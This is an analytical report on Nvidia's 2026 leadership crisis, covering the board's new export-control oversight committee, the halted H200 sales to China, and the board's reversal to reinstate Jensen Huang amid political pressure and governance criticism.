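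Nvidia's delayed 10-Q should show whether the company still held its licenses and what it planned to do with its H200 stock. The board's minutes would show whether the directors discussed the sales, and Delaware law lets shareholders inspect such records if they have a proper reason. If Huang's absence stopped the shipments, they should resume under a chief executive who wants the sales as much as he did.

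### The oversight committee

Nvidia's board made one change that clearly concerned exports. On the day of the call, the company announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee to oversee its national security policies, its compliance with export controls and its risks in global trade. It is a standing committee, so the board intended it to outlast the investigation of Huang.

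Suzanne Nora Johnson, a former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs, chairs the committee. The other members are Stephen Neal, a lawyer who used to chair the firm Cooley, and John Dabiri, an engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology. None of them built a career in export controls, which may be why the committee is to hire independent experts in law, national security and trade compliance. According to 财联社's translation, Jones told investors that the members would include outside advisers and lawyers, but Nvidia's press release lists only the three directors as members and gives the experts a supporting role.

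The committee must meet at least four times a year, with and without managers present. It also oversees the expansion of Nvidia's existing national security and global trade compliance teams. Both teams now report directly to the committee, and to Kress on day-to-day operations.

The double line of reporting is probably the most important part of the arrangement, because it lets an employee who suspects a customer of diverting chips bypass the chief executive and go to the directors. That would have been valuable at a company whose chief executive had spent a year denying a relationship with the former head of a suspected smuggling firm. It will work only if the directors ask good questions, and a committee that meets once a quarter could easily become a formality.

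The committee can question managers, commission advice and take a problem to the full board, as most board committees can. The announcement does not give it the power to approve or block a sale, and does not mention China, the H200 or the halt.

### Kress's decision or the board's

The committee is unlikely to have ended the shipments, since Nvidia announced the committee's creation only hours before Kress said they had stopped. The full board could have done so. Deccan Chronicle reported that Jones told investors the directors recognized that national security was changing Nvidia's market. According to 财联社's translation, he also said that the board was dealing with the immediate consequences for the company and strengthening its oversight.

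These remarks show that the board was paying attention to security, but not that it chose to stop selling the H200. Jones was describing pressures from outside the company. He also announced in his opening remarks that the board would not bring back Huang, had hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a successor, and had set up the new committee. In the published translation, which is abridged, he did not include the halt among these decisions. He left it to Kress, who mentioned it along with the sales figures and the forecast.

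A chief executive can normally stop a line of sales worth 2% of revenue without asking the board, and the directors had announced no limits on Kress's authority. But she had been in the job for five days, and Trump had personally announced the policy that allowed the sales, so she would have been unwise to end them without telling Jones. If anyone at Nvidia decided to stop the sales after Huang left, it was most likely Kress, with the board's knowledge and approval. If Beijing had already stopped letting the chips in, she had no decision to make and was only telling investors what had happened.

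## Huang's return and what remained of Kress's tenure

In his first public statement since resigning, Huang wrote on X that he would be honored to lead Nvidia again, according to Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*. A few hours later, on the call where Kress reported the halt, Jones told investors that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", AsiaOne reported.

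The board had said that it "does not intend" to reinstate Huang, which left it room to change its mind. But it had also hired a recruitment firm to find a successor, which made the refusal look final. Six days later, on Monday 23 November, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him.

### The campaign for Huang

Before Jones spoke, employees and technology executives including Elon Musk were already calling for Huang's return, and Trump had backed him. By the end of the week, these calls had grown much louder. On Friday 20 November, Paul Graham, who founded the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that "everyone in tech" thought the board had made a huge mistake, except the directors, who were "not in tech" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

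Graham was only partly right about the directors. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that several of the newer ones had worked at companies such as Taco Bell, PepsiCo and Eli Lilly. But Jones and others had long careers in technology or technology investing.

Many of Huang's supporters also had money at stake. Nolan reported that some investors feared Nvidia's support for other AI companies would weaken or collapse without him. These supporters may still have been good judges of who should run Nvidia, but they backed him partly to keep a generous partner.

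Trump had more influence than any of them. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the president had called him twice while he was out of the job. He also said Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to the board to give assurances about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on Truth Social that reinstating Huang would be "the best thing for the Company, and also, for the U.S.A." (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nvidia announced Huang's reinstatement within hours, and Trump said he had "convinced" the board.

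The Sunday post probably did not change the directors' minds on its own. Nvidia described a series of discussions and meetings with Huang, which would have been hard to fit into one night. Vance's offer suggests that the more important contact with the administration was private, though it is unclear from Huang's account when Vance made the offer or what officials then told the directors.

### The board's two grounds

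Nvidia's announcement gave two reasons for the reversal. After meeting with Huang, the directors were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". Input from "senior levels of the United States government" had also made them confident that reinstating him posed no national security risk.

The first ground fits Wired's account of the resignation, in which Huang's lies to the directors mattered more than the relationships. But Nvidia did not explain how a few meetings had repaired the damage from a year of denials. Huang made this harder to understand when he later testified to Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board and that the directors had not asked him about them directly until recently. Wired's sources had said that directors asked him about the businesswoman in 2025.

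Both accounts could be true if the directors' questions in 2025 were vague. Otherwise either Wired's sources or Huang must be wrong, and the directors should know which. Ricketts told Huang that he did not believe him and called for the committee to subpoena the board.

The directors had good reason to consult the government on national security, because it had access to intelligence that their lawyers lacked. But the president had publicly campaigned for the outcome that his officials' advice supported.

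Trump said on 23 November that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and "no reason to believe" that his return was a risk, but the federal investigation was still open. During the Senate hearing ten days later, Trump wrote that the investigation "should be strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be allowed to carry on if investigators found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

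These statements favor Huang, but they do not establish whether a foreign intelligence service learned anything useful from him. Huang says it did not. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate, he wrote that he never gave the businesswoman sensitive or confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. He also wrote that the government had never given him a defensive briefing, a warning to someone a foreign service may be targeting.

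Neither ground addressed the reason Jones had given investors on 17 November, that Huang's behavior had been inconsistent with Nvidia's code of conduct. The announcement of his return did not mention the code. Huang's relationship with an executive who reported to him still broke the rules, even if he was candid about it afterwards.

### Criticism of the board

*Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some specialists in corporate governance called the board incompetent for bringing Huang back, while others thought it had little choice. Critics quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) thought the reversal damaged the directors' credibility and cast doubt on their willingness to enforce the company's rules. Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, told the Associated Press that it was "crazy"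 to give in to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt Nvidia's reputation. She said shareholders should demand a new board.

Another criticism was that the directors had served too long to be independent. Nada Kakabadse, a professor at Henley Business School, told Huamani and Chan that eight years should be the limit. Jones and fellow director Tench Coxe, a venture capitalist, have been on the board since 1993. But long friendship cannot fully explain the reversal, because the same directors had accepted Huang's resignation eleven days earlier.

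The timing is harder to defend, because all ten directors voted to reinstate Huang before the board's own investigation had ended. They included the independent directors investigating him, who thereby declared themselves satisfied with his candor. If their lawyers find that he misled the board again, those directors will have to admit that they were wrong about him and decide what to do.

Nvidia replied that the investigation would "proceed to conclusion" and that Huang fully supported it. His return can also be defended on practical grounds. An inquiry of this kind can take months, and without him Nvidia would have had a temporary chief executive who was also its finance chief throughout. Dan Ives, the analyst who had praised Kress in 2024 and had since moved to Yorkville Ives & Co, said the board "knew it had no choice".

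The directors could have made Huang chief executive again but kept him off the board until the inquiry ended. That would have preserved some of their power over him, because Delaware law makes him hard to remove as a director. Instead, they gave him back his seat without waiting for the findings.

Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*, reported warnings of legal liability, political trouble and turmoil inside the company, and warnings that the board was now nearly powerless to hold Huang to account. The board's loss of power may prove the most serious problem. The directors had used their strongest sanction and reversed it in less than two weeks, so a threat to use it again would be much less convincing.

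On the day Huang was reinstated, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, vowed to investigate him, other Nvidia executives and the Trump administration once Democrats took control of Congress in January, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors. Republicans were just as tough on Huang at the December hearing. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, told him that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its relevant records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

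### The rise in the share price

Investors welcomed Huang's return. Nolan reported that Nvidia's shares were up 29% just before trading opened on 23 November and about 34% at midday, a gain of about $1 trillion for a company worth around $3 trillion. Kress's higher forecasts had lifted the shares by about 4% in after-hours trading the week before.

The shares had probably still not recovered all their losses since October. Even from the price after the earnings call, a 34% rise would bring a share that cost $100 in mid-October to only about $90, and the shares had sold off sharply that week.

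The S&P 500 rose 5%. Nvidia, which made up 6% or 7% of the index, accounted for only about two percentage points of that. The rise in other companies' shares suggests that investors thought Huang's absence had threatened the wider AI industry, including the companies that relied on Nvidia for money and guarantees.

This price movement was better evidence of Huang's value to shareholders than any earlier one in the affair, because the news came out before the market opened and was large enough to outweigh most other news that day. It makes Behan's view that the AI story could be bigger than Huang look much weaker. But investors also learned that morning that the government had declared Huang was not a security risk, which made severe action against Nvidia less likely. The effect of that declaration on the price can't be separated from the effect of his return.

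The higher share price also does not refute the board's critics. Day had stressed that directors owe their duty to shareholders, not to the chief executive, and the shareholders had just become much richer. But her objection was that a board that cannot discipline its chief executive may, in the longer term, lose shareholders more than they gained that morning. A security failure would also mostly harm people who own no Nvidia shares.

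### What stayed in place

Several of the changes made during Huang's absence survived it.

| | Under Kress | After 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Kress, as interim | Huang |
| Finance chief | Kress | Kress |
| Board chair | Jones | Jones |
| Investigation of Huang | Under way | Continues |
| National security and export committee | Newly formed | Remains, and is hiring lawyers |
| Chief compliance officer | No such post | Search begins |
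| Licensed Hopper shipments to China | Stopped | No resumption announced |

Jones's position is the clearest break with the past. Huang did not take the new post of chair when he returned, and Nvidia's *Board of Directors* page listed Jones as chair on the day of the reinstatement. Jones now had to supervise Huang, whose return he had publicly ruled out before declaring "every confidence" in him.

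The new chief compliance officer is to oversee compliance across the company and report to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. This should give directors a source of information about Huang other than Huang himself, which they lacked in 2025.

Huang announced further changes in his written testimony. Nvidia had created the post of vice president of global intelligence, and the chief security officer would report directly to Huang. The new reporting line raises security's rank in the company but also places it under the executive whose personal contacts had caused the concern. Nvidia did not say in the reinstatement announcement who would take over Kress's day-to-day oversight of the national security and trade compliance teams.

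Kress went back to being only finance chief, again working under Huang, who had reportedly belittled her that summer. Jones thanked her for "outstanding service", and Huang thanked her and the executive staff for leading the company. Nolan listed her future at Nvidia among the questions that Huang's return raised, although the announcement referred to her continuing responsibilities as finance chief.

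Kress's return to being only chief financial officer restored the safeguard of having two people certify Nvidia's accounts. If the company filed its delayed 10-Q after 23 November, Huang would be one of the two, certifying a quarter that he had led and Kress had presented.

### The guidance and the neocloud conditions

Nvidia neither repeated nor changed its guidance when it announced Huang's return. Guidance normally stands until the company replaces it, and Nvidia's next results are likely to come in late February 2027. Until then, investors have the figures Kress gave, including forecast growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028.

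Huang had little reason to revise the forecasts, since they rested mostly on orders and supply agreements from his own time in charge. He could most easily drop the assumption of no data-center computing revenue from China, but that would barely change the total.

The reinstatement announcement did not mention the neocloud conditions either. If Kress was right that her commentary only described existing contracts, those contracts still bound Nvidia after Huang returned. But the conditions mainly protect Nvidia, so it could waive them for a partner it wanted to help, and a waiver might not become public until a later filing. By early December there was no sign that Nvidia had waived them.

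Her promise to be more selective about future deals is less secure, because Huang had championed the deals she reportedly resisted. As finance chief she could still argue for smaller guarantees, as she was said to have done with OpenAI's, but he could overrule her.

Nvidia did ask more of some neoclouds after Huang's return, for security reasons. On 30 November it said that an expanded compliance program would use its Fleet Intelligence software with neoclouds outside the United States, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The software helps verify the identity and location of chips after Nvidia sells them. The program was to cover more than 100,000 data-center chips, about a sixth of the number of H200s that Reuters had reported in Hong Kong.

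Tracking a chip's location would not reveal who was using it remotely. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed Huang about this at the December hearing. Huang replied that the people renting the computing power were "not my customers", which made it hard for Nvidia to know who they were. He also acknowledged that some customers and countries might refuse the software.

### China sales after Huang's return

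Huang was the leading advocate of selling to China, and many people there welcomed his return. His reinstatement was among the most discussed topics on the social network Weibo, and the investor Duan Yongping wrote that he was very happy about it. But an editorial in the state-backed Global Times on 24 November warned readers not to take his return as a sign that Washington would ease its restrictions, and said China needed to become more self-reliant in chips.

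On the day of the reinstatement, the US government put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist. The listing gave Nvidia another reason to be cautious about Alibaba, one of its largest potential Chinese customers, although it did not by itself end the parent company's permission to buy the H200.

Huang resumed arguing for the sales within days. In remarks prepared for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December, he said that shutting out American suppliers could give Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, a protected home market in which to grow. He compared this to 5G mobile networks and said the United States must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had written in July that the United States should not sell powerful chips to China at all.

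Two days later Huang told the Senate that American companies should be able to sell older generations of technology abroad if the government permitted it. The H200 fits that description. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called his position "totally unacceptable". In his written testimony, which was more careful, Huang argued that the world's AI should run on American technology, but that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country. He added that the government sets the policy and Nvidia must comply.

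Nvidia had not announced a resumption of shipments by 5 December, and the White House had not publicly withdrawn its permission. Neither Huang's written testimony nor Nvidia's announcement of his return mentioned the H200 or the halt. After the hearing, White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton told Newsweek that America's "most advanced chips" must not go to Chinese shell companies, but that description does not cover the H200.

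The continued halt is some evidence against the idea that Nvidia stopped shipping only because Huang had gone. He was back in charge and still believed in the sales, and as far as outsiders knew, Nvidia still had the licenses. But twelve days is a short time, and he spent much of it preparing for and answering questions from Congress about chips reaching China. Even a chief executive determined to restart the trade would probably have waited until the hearings were over. The committee had authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
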